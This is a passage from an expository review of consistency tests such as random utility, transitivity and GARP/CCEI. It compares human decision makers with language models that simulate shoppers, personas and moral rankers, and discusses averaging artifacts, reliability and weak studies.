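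A model that always gives the majority answer fails a transitivity test, but it matches six of the nine individual answers in the table. No consistent model matches as many. For example, one that ranks coffee first, tea second and cocoa third matches only five, because it gets the last question wrong for two of the three groups. The circular model is therefore a better simulation of this population, but it is wrong as a simulation of any one member, since nobody in the population has circular preferences.

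### Two tests for answers that vary

A random utility model treats each answer as the product of a ranking drawn at random from a fixed mixture, such as the three groups of drinkers. With three options, A, B and C, the test is simple. Any single ranking makes either one or two of these statements true: "A over B", "B over C", "C over A". All three or none would be a cycle. The average over any mixture of rankings must therefore also lie between 1 and 2:

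> 1 ≤ P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

P(A over B) is the share of answers that pick A when the choice is between A and B. The drinkers pass because their three shares are each two thirds and add up to exactly 2.

Weak stochastic transitivity is a different condition, which requires that if A is chosen over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, then A is chosen over C at least half the time. The drinkers fail it because most choose coffee over tea and tea over cocoa, but only a third choose coffee over cocoa. The condition suits one person who has a single ranking and sometimes makes mistakes, as long as the mistakes never outnumber the correct choices for any pair.

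Neither condition implies the other. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, give a numerical example of each mismatch. Here they are alongside the drinkers and two other cases:

| | A over B | B over C | C over A | Sum | Random utility | Weak stochastic transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three groups of drinkers | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2 | Pass | Fail |
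| Majority answer every time | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Fail | Fail |
| Wasson and colleagues, mild cycle | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 | Pass | Fail |
| Wasson and colleagues, unanimous steps | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | Fail | Pass |
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Pass | Pass |

If everyone prefers A to B and B to C, but half prefer C to A, the population's choices fail the random utility test. Anyone who ranks A above B and B above C must also rank A above C, so no mixture of rankings can produce that split.

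The drinkers' answers and the constant majority answers can come from the same model. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the model reproduces the population exactly, picking each majority drink two thirds of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises each share to 0.8 and their sum from 2 to 2.4, and at a temperature of zero the sum is 3. A researcher who lowers the temperature to get cleaner data would therefore conclude that no rational population could have given these answers, even though the model reproduces one exactly at a temperature of 1.

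A model that answered by coin toss would pass both tests, so a pass doesn't show that a model has any preferences. Other patterns of answers are less likely to pass as the number of options grows. With three options, two thirds of all possible combinations of shares satisfy the random utility condition and three quarters satisfy weak stochastic transitivity. With five, Song and colleagues put the figures at 5% and 12%. Their Llama models rarely failed either test, but this result is hard to interpret because models that picked gambles at random would also have rarely failed.

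Because of sampling error, a sample from the drinkers would give a sum slightly above 2 about half the time, so the researcher needs a statistical test to judge whether the excess is larger than chance would produce. Weak stochastic transitivity has a similar borderline at shares of exactly one half. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) covers this case, which an earlier test had left out.

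### What happens when researchers test language models

Wasson and colleagues asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, such as hurting someone or betraying a friend. Each test covered all 21 pairs of seven kinds of violation. With six levels of severity and two orders of presentation, there were 12 tests per model and 60 in all. The models satisfied weak stochastic transitivity in 36 of them and the random utility condition in only 13. Sampling error can't explain the failures, because the researchers read the probabilities directly from the models instead of estimating them from repeated answers. To do so, they had to switch off step-by-step reasoning, which might have changed the results.

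When each model's answers were averaged over all 12 tests, four of the five models passed both conditions and had nearly the same moral ranking. Gemini 2.5 Flash had failed the random utility condition in all 12 individual tests, but its averages passed.

Averaging can hide inconsistent choices. A model that always picks the first option chooses coffee from "coffee or tea", tea from "tea or cocoa" and cocoa from "cocoa or coffee", which is a cycle. Reversing the order within each pair produces the opposite cycle. Averaged over both orders, each option in a pair is chosen half the time, so the model passes both tests, as the coin toss does. Researchers should therefore test each wording and order separately before pooling them. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity level that Wasson and colleagues examined, reversing the order changed the ranking or the violations.

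*Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (Chang, Saito and Zhu, 2026) applied the random utility test to shopping. The researchers told GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash to buy an Apple Watch for themselves and offered them 8,807 menus drawn from 18 watches. Each model chose from each menu 2,000 times, making more than 17 million choices in total. Eighteen watches have about 6 quadrillion possible rankings, and the paper's main contribution is an algorithm that can test for a mixture of them in about two minutes. Both models failed the test, even though the researchers shuffled the watches in every query, which pools choices across different orders.

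With so much data, even a trivial discrepancy could cause a failure, so the size of the discrepancy matters more than whether a model passes. The gap between GPT-6 Luna's answers and the nearest ones that pass is about as large as the change from moving ten percentage points from one watch to another in every menu. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, it is about five points. These gaps are not trivial, but a simulation with errors of that size could still help forecast which watch will sell best.

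Chawla and colleagues looked directly for a mixture of rankings. They had seven models compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might hit. The answers broke strong stochastic transitivity, a stricter condition that *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) also discusses. This condition requires that if A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A beats C at least 70% of the time. One ranking with independent noise should satisfy it, so Chawla and colleagues concluded that the models did not have a single ranking. (They use "random utility" only for a single ranking with independent noise, which would exclude the three groups of drinkers.) A mixture of up to five rankings usually predicted held-out comparisons at least as well as one ranking did.

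They also fitted mixtures to human answers to the car dilemmas. A ranking that mostly protects children and pregnant women accounted for 59% of the answers, and one that protects high-status people accounted for 26%. Google's Gemma 4 31B had a single ranking, which resembled the majority's. Its answers were more orderly than the human ones but did not reflect the minority's ranking.

However, a mixture of rankings doesn't have to correspond to different kinds of people. When DeepSeek-R1 14B compared the populations of 50 American cities, two of its rankings put Denver third and its main ranking put it 41st. People can reasonably disagree about whom a car should hit, but a city's population is a matter of fact, so the mixture here reflects confusion. None of these experiments assigned the models personas, so they can't show whether a synthetic population has the right mixture.

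### The average shopper

Population averages cause the same trouble in budget tests. Suppose that two shoppers each have $10 a week for coffee and fruit. Ann always buys five boxes of fruit first and spends what is left on coffee. Ben buys five bags of coffee first and spends what is left on fruit. In the table, each basket lists the bags of coffee and then the boxes of fruit:

| | Ann | Ben | Average |
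|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1: coffee $1, fruit $2 | (0, 5) | (5, 2½) | (2½, 3¾) |
| Week 2: coffee $2, fruit $1 | (2½, 5) | (5, 0) | (3¾, 2½) |

Ann and Ben both satisfy GARP, because Ann could not have afforded her second basket in week 1 and Ben could not have afforded his first basket in week 2. But each week's average basket would have cost only $8.75 in the other week, so the average baskets violate GARP, with a CCEI of 0.875.

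This happens because Ann has no money left for coffee when fruit is expensive, and Ben has none left for fruit when coffee is expensive. The average therefore shifts towards whichever good costs more. If each shopper had spent a fixed share of their money on each good, the average would have passed, even if their shares differed. Reusens and colleagues describe how the choices of many AI shopping agents add up to market demand. A researcher who applied GARP to that total could find violations even if every agent were consistent.

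The random utility approach also works for budgets. Chang and colleagues build on a method by Kitamura and Stoye, which cuts each budget line into segments at the points where other lines cross it. In the coffee and fruit example, a consistent shopper can buy less than 3⅓ bags of coffee in week 1 or less than 3⅓ boxes of fruit in week 2, but not both. If everyone is consistent, the shares of people who do each can't add up to more than 100%. For Ann and Ben, the shares are 50% and 50%, which passes. If they were 70% and 50%, at least 20% of the population would have to be inconsistent.

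This test needs the mix of tastes to stay the same from week to week, but it doesn't involve tracking individual shoppers, so it suits simulated customers sampled in separate calls. It could also detect a model that, like Gui and Toubia's, simulates a different kind of customer when the price changes.

### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

The preference-reversal experiment, which Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic first ran on people in the 1970s, shows most clearly how much separate samples can reveal about inconsistency within a person. People offered an 80% chance of $10 or a 20% chance of $40 often choose the safer gamble, but ask for a higher price to sell the riskier one. If someone does both, their choice and their prices imply opposite rankings of the gambles.

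One experimenter put 28 pairs of such gambles to Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. The experimenter sampled the choice and each of the two selling prices ten times, all in separate calls, so no choice belonged to a particular pair of prices. The experimenter then calculated how often a randomly drawn choice would disagree with randomly drawn prices. This rate was 48.4% at the models' lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest.

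A result of 48.4% means little on its own, because a coin toss would score 50%. A population would also score 50% if half the people consistently favored the safer gamble, half consistently favored the riskier one, and one person's choice was matched with another's prices. The choices and prices would disagree half the time even though each person was consistent.

The totals are more informative when they differ. Suppose eight people in ten choose the safer gamble, but only three in ten put a higher price on it. Then at least five in ten must have chosen the safer gamble and priced the riskier one higher, however we match the choices with the prices. The share of inconsistent people could be anywhere from five to nine in ten, and separate samples can't narrow that range.

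In the experiment, this minimum averaged 34.2% at the lowest reasoning settings and 27.1% at the highest. Some of that is noise, because with only ten samples of each answer, the two shares would differ by more than 15 percentage points on average even if both true rates were one half. But noise should push equally in both directions. At the lowest settings, choosing the safer gamble while pricing the riskier one higher accounted for 38.9 of the 48.4 points of conflict between choices and prices, and the opposite pattern for only 9.5. The models could also evaluate gambles, since their choices and prices rarely conflicted when one gamble was plainly better than the other. Differences in taste between consistent people are therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

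To measure how often a simulated person reverses their preferences, the researcher would have to collect the choice and both prices from that same person. Asking for all three in one conversation, in varying order, would be closer to the human experiment, but the model could then adjust its prices to match a choice it had already made.

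## How consistent are real people?

Real people often violate rationality axioms, though usually by small amounts. No subject in *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior* satisfied GARP, but the median subject had a CCEI of about 0.96 and 59 violations, compared with more than 4,500 violations for the median simulated random chooser. A researcher who rejected every simulated shopper with a violation would have to reject all of these people too.

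The share of people who pass depends heavily on the test. In *For Love or Reward?*, an experiment on giving money to parents and to strangers, about 90% of participants satisfied GARP. Harbaugh and colleagues describe two earlier experiments with students. In one, 142 students shared money under eight different budgets, and 9% violated the axioms. In the other, 42 students spent ten budgets on a range of consumer goods, and 57% violated them.

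Average CCEI scores vary less. Chen and colleagues, in their study of GPT, collected averages from earlier human studies, which ranged from 0.81 to 0.99 with a mean of 0.918. Their own American participants scored towards the top of that range. But even these averages are hard to compare across studies, because the tests differ in power. The table below covers three groups: the children and students tested by Harbaugh and colleagues, a panel of Dutch adults from *Who Is (More) Rational?* by Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), and the Chinese supermarket customers in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, whose first author is a different Chen.

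| People and task | Mean CCEI | Mean CCEI of random choosers | People with no violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7-year-olds, snacks | 0.93 | 0.648 | 26% |
| 11-year-olds, snacks | 0.96 | 0.648 | 62% |
| Undergraduates, snacks | 0.94 | 0.648 | 65% |
| Dutch adults, investments | 0.881 | – | – |
| Chinese customers, investments | 0.941 | 0.635 | 28% |
| The same customers, groceries | 0.946 | 0.847 | 16% |

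The Chinese customers had almost the same average score for investments as for groceries. But random choosers would have scored 0.847 on the grocery budgets, so the customers beat them by only 0.1, compared with 0.3 in the investment task. Researchers should therefore compare a simulated score with people's scores on the same budgets, not with a general human average.

### Age, education and income

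Children become more consistent between the ages of 7 and 11, and then seem to stop improving. On average, 4.3 of the 7-year-olds' 11 snack choices were part of a violation, compared with 2.1 for the 11-year-olds and 2.0 for the undergraduates. The groups were small, with 31, 42 and 55 people. Harbaugh and colleagues warn against treating the 26% of 7-year-olds who passed as the share who can choose rationally, because fewer would have passed a harder test. Among the 11-year-olds, they found no significant relationship between consistency and scores on a mathematics test.

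Choi and colleagues tested 1,182 adults from a panel that represents the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each made 25 decisions about how to divide points between two accounts, knowing that only one account, picked at random, would pay out. The average CCEI was 5.1 percentage points lower for older people than for younger ones, 3.3 points lower for people on low incomes than for those on high incomes, 2.6 points lower for less educated people than for more educated ones, and 2.4 points lower for women than for men.

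These gaps don't appear in every study. In *For Love or Reward?*, men were again more likely than women to satisfy GARP, but age and education made no difference. Among the Chinese customers, none of age, education, income or sex clearly predicted the CCEI in the investment task. Researchers therefore have no standard figure for how consistent a simulated person of a given age and education should be.

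How people make decisions also affects their consistency, at least for transitivity. *Measurements of Rationality* sorted people by decision strategy and found transitive preferences in only 40% of one group, who considered just part of the information about each option.

### Does the same person get the same score twice?

*On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements* (Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues, 2022) analyzes three new experiments and five published datasets, with more than 1,600 participants in total. In the new experiments, people divided imaginary money between themselves and their best friend at varying exchange rates, then repeated the task later. The researchers calculated the reliability of people's rationality scores, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people. Reliability is 1 if everyone's score repeats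 exactly and 0 if the scores don't distinguish people at all. By the standard the researchers adopted, reliability below 0.5 is poor, and good reliability starts at 0.75.

In the second experiment, 148 people made 40 choices in each round. The reliability of the CCEI was between 0.43 and 0.52, depending on whether people chose from a diagram, from a list or with a slider. It was only about 0.4 when the researchers compared the same person's scores across these formats. About five months later, 97 of the participants repeated the diagram version. Reliability over this gap was 0.511 for the CCEI and 0.526 for the Houtman-Maks index, about the same as within a single session, so some differences between people persist.

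Nitsch and colleagues mostly measured reliability in the published datasets by comparing one half of a person's choices with the other half. The reliability of the CCEI ranged from 0.18 to 0.50. It was highest in the Dutch data, at 0.503, but the reliability of the Houtman-Maks index in the same data was only 0.158.

A reliability of 0.5 is too low for predicting an individual's score. If scores have variance V and reliability r, predicting that everyone will get the average score next time gives an expected squared error of V. Predicting that each person will repeat their last score gives 2(1 − r)V, because both scores contain random error. At r = 0.5 the two methods are equally good, and below that the average is better. In the data that Nitsch and colleagues analyzed, people's own earlier scores predicted their next scores about half as accurately as the population average did.

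The best simple prediction combines the two:

> predicted score = average + r × (last score − average)

If the average score is 0.94 and the reliability is 0.5, the predicted score on a second test for someone who first scored 0.80 is 0.87. A digital twin that scored 0.80 would be partly reproducing the chance error in that person's first score.

Nitsch and colleagues suggest that reliability is low mainly because most people are about equally consistent, which makes them hard to rank, just as a bathroom scale accurate to within a kilogram cannot rank people who all weigh between 70 and 71 kilograms. Careless slips don't seem to be the main cause, since letting participants revise some of their choices improved neither consistency nor reliability.

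But this explanation doesn't fit every case. In *Influence of memory processes on choice-consistency*, participants' CCEI scores on two sets of choices had a correlation of −0.033, even though scores varied enough between people for a relationship to show. The Houtman-Maks and minimum cost indices were more stable, with correlations of 0.303 and 0.353. The CCEI may be especially unstable because it depends on the worst violation.

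### From the experiment to the supermarket

These comparisons all involve similar tasks. The supermarket study by Chen and colleagues is a stronger test because it compares people's choices in an experiment with what they bought in ordinary life. The researchers obtained records from a chain with more than 400 stores in southern China and identified 6,144 customers who had bought both meat and vegetables in every month of 2019 and 2020. Of these, 1,055 agreed to take part in an experiment at a nearby store.

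Each participant made 22 investment decisions, dividing 100 tokens between two accounts that were equally likely to pay out. A token's cash value differed between the accounts and changed from one decision to the next. For the groceries, the researchers treated each month as one choice between meat and vegetables, and worked out the prices from the customer's purchases.

The correlation between the two CCEI scores was −0.011. Other indices gave similar correlations: 0.050 for the Houtman-Maks index, −0.006 for the money pump index and −0.007 for the minimum cost index.

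To find out whether the problem was the change of setting or the change from investments to food, Chen and colleagues recruited another 302 customers for an experiment in which they made the same investment decisions, divided money with a stranger, and spent 50 yuan at a time on ham and tomatoes. The researchers also compared different groceries and different years within the supermarket records, with no purchase appearing on both sides of a comparison.

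| CCEI scores compared | People | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Investment task and supermarket | 1,055 | −0.011 |
| Investment task and sharing task | 302 | 0.412 |
| Investment task and food task | 302 | 0.305 |
| Sharing task and food task | 302 | 0.254 |
| Different groceries in the supermarket | 822 | −0.046 to 0.173 |
| Different years in the supermarket | 938 | 0.112 to 0.186 |

Spending on food in an experiment resembled investing in an experiment more than investing resembled shopping, so the setting seems to matter more than the goods.

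Noise alone probably doesn't explain the lack of a clear correlation between the investment and supermarket scores, even though the supermarket scores barely correlate with themselves from one period to another. Random error weakens a correlation by a factor equal to the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If we assume a reliability of 0.5 for the investment score and 0.15 for the supermarket score, the factor is √(0.5 × 0.15), or about 0.27. So if the investment task and the supermarket measured exactly the same trait, the correlation should still have been about 0.27. With 1,055 people, the standard error is only about 0.03, so a correlation of that size would have been easy to see.

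Chen and colleagues also tried a stricter standard of consistency, under which a customer with more to spend must buy more of both goods. This made consistency in the supermarket fairly repeatable, raising its correlations between different years to between 0.45 and 0.50. But consistency in the supermarket was still unrelated to consistency in the experiment, with a correlation of −0.016.

The two settings differ in several ways that could explain this. Customers' tastes change over the year, for example, and the researchers found that people favored vegetables more in spring. Prices are also harder to measure than in an experiment. If someone switches from pork to beef, the average price they pay for meat goes up even though the store's prices haven't changed.

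Rules of thumb may have produced some of the agreement between tasks in the experiments, including part of the 0.412 correlation between investing and sharing money with a stranger. About a quarter of participants chose near the middle of the range in the investment task whenever the two prices were similar. Of these people, 45% did the same when sharing money, compared with 20% of everyone else.

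Grocery purchases looked much more random than choices in the experiment. Chen and colleagues used a statistical test by Cherchye and colleagues that starts by assuming random behavior. By this test, 77% of the 1,055 customers qualified as approximate utility maximizers in the experiment, but only 23% did in the supermarket. Customers who qualified in the experiment were no more likely than the others to qualify in the supermarket.

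### Consistency as a sign of good decisions

Many economists treat consistency as a measure of how well people make decisions. Choi and colleagues argue that if no utility function fits a person's choices, the choices cannot be serving a purpose. They prefer experiments because a strange purchase in ordinary life may have a good reason that the researcher can't see. In an experiment, everyone has the same information and faces the same kinds of budgets, so a low consistency score is more likely to reflect poor decisions.

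They don't consider consistency sufficient for a good decision, since someone who follows a mechanical rule, such as always choosing the first account, is also consistent. To catch such rules, they added a mirror image of each person's choices to the data, with the two accounts swapped. Someone who cared only about the money should choose the same way after the swap. On this stricter test, the average CCEI fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

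The main evidence in "Who Is (More) Rational?" comes from the wealth of 517 Dutch households. An increase of one standard deviation in the CCEI of the person who handled the household's finances went with about 18% more wealth, after adjusting for income, education, occupation and family circumstances. Other versions of the analysis gave estimates between 15% and 19%. Further adjusting for past income, attitudes to risk, conscientiousness or expected lifespan barely changed the result. More consistent people were also more likely to own their homes, which Dutch tax rules reward.

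The 18% estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 33%, and the data cannot show that consistency makes people richer. But the low reliability of individual scores doesn't undermine the finding, because random errors tend to cancel out over hundreds of households and, if anything, would make the relationship look weaker than it is.

The supermarket results are harder to reconcile with the claim by Choi and colleagues that their experiment measures an ability that "applies across domains". Chen and colleagues suggest that more than one ability may be involved, because an experiment presents an unfamiliar problem, while grocery shopping is routine. Their data give this some support. People who did better on a short reasoning test were better at avoiding plainly inferior investments, but no more consistent in the supermarket. People who shopped more often were more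 consistent in the supermarket, but not in the experiment. Choosing a mortgage is probably more like the experiment than like buying vegetables, so scores in the experiment could be related to wealth without being related to consistency in the supermarket.

A simulation of grocery shoppers has to reproduce their inconsistent purchases, whether these come from poor decisions or from seasonal changes such as the arrival of fresh spring vegetables. Among the 1,055 Chinese customers, scores in an investment experiment barely predicted who shopped consistently. A company that adjusted its simulated customers to match real people's scores in that experiment would therefore still need real purchase records to find out whether the simulated customers shop like the real ones.

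## How consistent are simulated people, and does the assigned persona change it?

On budget tests, simulated people have mostly scored higher than real ones, and the persona has hardly affected their scores. In older and smaller models, the wording of the question has mattered much more.

In the best-known of these tests, a 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo played an unspecified human decision maker. The researchers also recruited a representative sample of 347 Americans and split them among three versions of the four budget tasks. The table gives average CCEI scores for people and the model on the main version, then for the model on the two variants.

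| Task | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, prices restated | GPT-3.5, 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investing | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Now or in a month | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Sharing | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

In the main version, between 81 and 95 of the model's 100 runs contained no GARP violation, depending on the task. The budgets could detect careless choices, since 99.9% of simulated random choosers violated GARP.

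The model also responded to prices more reliably than people did. Chen and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the relative price of the two goods and the relative quantities chosen, which is −1 for someone who always buys relatively less of a good as its relative price rises. The average correlation was between −0.95 and −0.99 for the model and between −0.67 and −0.83 for people.

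### One utility function for four kinds of choice

Chen and colleagues also fitted a utility function with two parameters to the choices. The weight measures how much one good matters compared with the other, and is 0.5 for someone who values both equally. The substitution parameter measures how readily the chooser switches to the cheaper good, and reaches 1 for someone who treats the goods as interchangeable.

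| Task | What the weight applies to | Weight, people | Weight, GPT-3.5 | Substitution, people | Substitution, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investing | The better outcome | 0.618 | 0.508 | 0.335 | 0.488 |
| Now or in a month | Money now | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.981 | 0.466 |
| Sharing | One's own payoff | 0.735 | 0.512 | 0.330 | 0.520 |
| Meat and tomatoes | Meat | 0.583 | 0.501 | 0.386 | 0.491 |

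People gave more weight to their own payoff than to a stranger's, and they treated money now and money later as almost interchangeable. For the model, the estimates of both parameters were close to 0.5 in all four tasks, so its choices gave a stranger's payoff about as much weight as its own. The estimates also varied much less between runs of the model than between people.

With both parameters at 0.5, the chooser in effect maximizes √x + √y, where x and y are the quantities of the two goods. The best quantity of each good is proportional to 1/p², where p is its price, so the amount spent on it is proportional to 1/p. The prompts stated prices as the number of units that one point would buy, which is 1/p. A chooser with no notion of utility could therefore make the same choices by dividing the points in proportion to the two numbers in the prompt. For example, if a point buys 2 units of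 meat or 1 unit of tomatoes, the chooser would spend about 67 points on meat and 33 on tomatoes.

This would explain why the model seemed to have the same tastes in four unrelated tasks. But Chen and colleagues don't propose this explanation, and confirming it would require going through the individual choices.

### The same budgets in different words

In one variant, Chen and colleagues stated prices as points per unit instead of units per point. The budgets were identical, but the model's scores fell in every task, and its response to prices almost disappeared in some. The correlation between relative prices and relative quantities was −0.05 for investing and 0.27 for sharing, so in sharing the model tended to buy relatively more of whatever had become more expensive.

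In the other variant, the model had to pick one of 11 baskets on each budget line. Its scores fell again, and it more often spent everything on one good. People's scores also fell in both variants, but by less.

Chen and colleagues suspect that the model was copying common phrases from its training text. Text about dividing money often mentions a "50-50 split", so the model might choose the midpoint when prices are described in an unfamiliar way. When the options are presented as a list, it might instead follow the phrase "all or nothing" and choose the first or last item.

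This conjecture can't fully explain the model's low score, because fixed rules like these always satisfy GARP. The model must have switched between rules or departed from them in ways that didn't fit the prices.

Simulated people may divide points in proportion to the numbers in the prompt, which could explain part of the change. In the restated version, a unit of meat costs half a point and a unit of tomatoes costs one point, so this rule now puts 33 points into meat and 67 into tomatoes, which buys about 67 units of each. Buying equal quantities at any prices would resemble the flat response in the investment task, and errors around those quantities could produce violations.

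Larger models have since become less sensitive to format. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) repeated the investing and sharing tasks with four models, again with 100 runs of 25 choices per condition. In the main version, the model made its choices one at a time in a continuing conversation and could enter any amounts. One variant put all 25 choices into a single prompt, and another offered 21 options per budget.

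| Average CCEI | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investing, main version | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.953 | 0.980 |
| Investing, single prompt | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.841 | 0.739 |
| Investing, 21 options | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.853 | 0.902 |
| Sharing, main version | 0.994 | 0.999 | 0.968 | 0.994 |
| Sharing, single prompt | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.756 | 0.889 |
| Sharing, 21 options | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.936 | 0.916 |

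The format barely affected GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, but it lowered the two small models' scores by as much as 0.24. Wang and colleagues did not try restating the prices, the change that gave GPT-3.5 its lowest score, so their results don't show whether larger models can handle it.

Choices can change even when the CCEI stays stable. Wang and colleagues also had the models play games about sharing money, contributing to a common fund and taking risks. Switching from free answers to a list of options significantly changed the average choice in 55% of their comparisons, and it affected every model in some games.

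Studies of newer models without personas also find consistent rankings that still depend on presentation. Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models on investment portfolios, and at least 95% of the chains they scored were transitive in every model except Claude 4.5 Haiku, at 86%. Rewording the question lowered the score of one small model, Qwen3 8B, by up to 6 percentage points. In moral-choice tests by Wasson and colleagues, GPT-5.2 satisfied weak stochastic transitivity in 10 of 12 tests, more than any of the other four models, but its two failures show that its consistency also depended on which violations it compared or in what order.

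*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise concludes that revealed-preference results for language models vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject of the choices. A CCEI for "GPT" or "a simulated shopper" is therefore hard to interpret without the exact prompt.

### The same score for every persona

If a simulation captures how people differ, its scores should change when the researcher changes the person it plays. Chen and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-3.5 to act as a female or male decision maker, a young child or an elderly person, someone with an elementary school or a college education, and an Asian or African American person. None of these descriptions significantly changed the CCEI, the response to prices or the estimated preferences. Among the human participants, consistency and preferences varied with demographic characteristics.

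The simulated child is the clearest failure. Human studies disagree about the effects of education and sex, but Harbaugh and colleagues found that 7-year-olds were much less consistent than 11-year-olds. So a model that plays a young child as a near-perfect utility maximizer is probably not simulating a child.

The prompt may be part of the reason the model ignored demographic details. Its basic instructions included "use your best judgment", which is poorly suited to eliciting the choices of a 7-year-old. Chen and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to prevent offensive or discriminatory output may also have contributed. They find the result reassuring because it suggests that the model's decisions are equally good for every group of users. That is desirable in a financial adviser, but a simulation should reproduce the differences between groups.

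Wang and colleagues repeated the test with the same demographic descriptions and added occupations, such as mathematician, each with a list of the job's duties. They compared the results with the main version across four models, two tasks and 14 personas, and found no significant difference in the CCEI in any of the 112 comparisons.

This is fairly strong evidence that the personas had little effect. Wang and colleagues designed the experiment to detect differences of 0.01, and the gap between older and younger adults in the Dutch study by Choi and colleagues was about 0.05. A gap that large should have been visible, at least in the models whose scores varied little between runs. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 already scored so high that a persona could hardly have raised their scores, but it could still have lowered them.

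The personas did affect the models' choices in the games, significantly changing the average choice in 35.7% of comparisons. Occupations did so more often (48.3%) than demographic descriptions (26.3%). Personas had the largest effect on the smallest offer a model would accept in the ultimatum game, where rejecting an offer leaves both players with nothing. Without a persona, GPT-4o accepted $1 out of $100 in all 100 runs, which few people would do.

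Choices can change while the CCEI stays the same because GARP doesn't restrict what people want. A selfish person and a generous one can both be perfectly consistent. If a persona changes only the simulated person's tastes, the score will stay near 1. The score falls only when choices contradict each other, and none of these prompts asked the model to make mistakes.

Wang and colleagues report that all four models passed a "Turing test" on their CCEI scores. They repeatedly drew one score from a model and one from a person, then checked which was more likely under the distribution of human scores. In more than half of these comparisons, the model's score was at least as likely as the person's. But a model that always got the most common human score would pass easily without reproducing any of the variation between people.

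*Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, that a simulated population should reproduce both the distribution of people's answers and the correlations between them. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 would struggle to meet it. Across the games, the standard deviation of choices was 5% of the available range for GPT-4o, 3% for DeepSeek-V3 and 23% for people.

More detailed personas may not solve this. *Pay What LLM Wants* (2025) built personas from 522 real people to predict what they would pay for music and art when they could name their own price. The models relied heavily on a small part of each persona with every prompt the researchers tried. Digital twins contain far more information about a person than "a female decision maker", but published GARP tests of them are hard to find, so we don't know whether the extra information affects their consistency.

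### The inconsistent experts

*Economic Rationality under Specialization* (Wen, 2025) reports a very large effect of personas. Wen set up three assistants on o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, and gave each 100 runs of 25 budget choices. The basic assistant had an average CCEI of 0.916, compared with 0.298 for the economist and 0.127 for the biotechnology expert. Andrews cites the study as evidence that specialized roles substantially reduce compliance with GARP.

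Samples of this size would be large enough to detect such differences, but there are good reasons to doubt the results. Wen counts 99 GARP violations for the basic assistant and 88 for the biotechnology expert, so the model was already inconsistent without an expert persona. When Wen ran the basic assistant again, the count fell to 70, but the average CCEI also fell, to 0.850. Wen also gives GPT's average CCEI in the experiment by Chen and colleagues as 0.873, but they reported at least 0.997 on each main task.

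The expert scores are suspiciously low. Random choosers averaged about 0.64 on the 22 investment budgets that Chinese supermarket customers faced in an earlier study. To score 0.125, a shopper would have to do much worse than choose at random. Suppose coffee costs $1 a bag and fruit $8 a box, and the shopper spends all $100 on fruit, getting 12½ boxes. The prices then switch, and the shopper spends all $100 on coffee, getting 12½ bags. Each basket would have cost only $12.50 at the other prices, so the CCEI is 0.125. The experts may have behaved like this, but an error in matching answers to prices could produce the same pattern.

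Wen attributes the lower consistency to experts pursuing the goals of their field, such as safety, at the expense of economic rationality. But a strong preference can still be consistent. A biotechnologist who always spends the whole budget on the safer product, whatever the prices, satisfies GARP. Wang and colleagues found that occupational personas had no detectable effect on consistency in any of four models, though o1-mini wasn't among them. Until somebody replicates Wen's result, it is weak evidence that expert personas make models less consistent.

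### Reasoning and emotional personas

Many current models can write out their reasoning before they answer. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models with and without this step in *Sparks of Rationality*. They scored compliance with the four axioms behind expected utility: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Models consistently complied more often with reasoning switched on.

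Tak and colleagues tested completeness by asking each question twice, with the options in opposite orders. They counted a violation if the model couldn't decide or its choice depended on the order. To test continuity, they offered a choice between a sure $20 and a gamble that paid either $30 or $10, raising the chance of $30 from 0 to 100% in steps of five points. A consistent chooser should switch to the gamble once and not switch back.

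However, in the continuity and independence tests, the prompt included an instruction to maximize monetary gain. A model can follow that instruction by comparing expected payoffs correctly, without using preferences of its own or those of a simulated person. Better scores on these tests may therefore reflect better arithmetic rather than a more coherent character.

Tak and colleagues also told Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, to act like a person feeling fear, anger, joy or sadness. These emotional personas slightly lowered its compliance with the axioms, and stronger emotions lowered it more. This small drop differs from what Wang and colleagues found for personas based on demographics and occupations.

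The effect on the choices was much larger. Without an emotion, the model gambled almost exactly when the gamble had the higher expected payoff. With fear, it almost never gambled, even when gambling paid more on average, as with a 40% chance of $144 against a sure $50. Fear tends to make people more cautious, but they still respond to the size of the prize. A consistency test wouldn't detect this exaggeration, because always refusing to gamble fits a single preference ordering.

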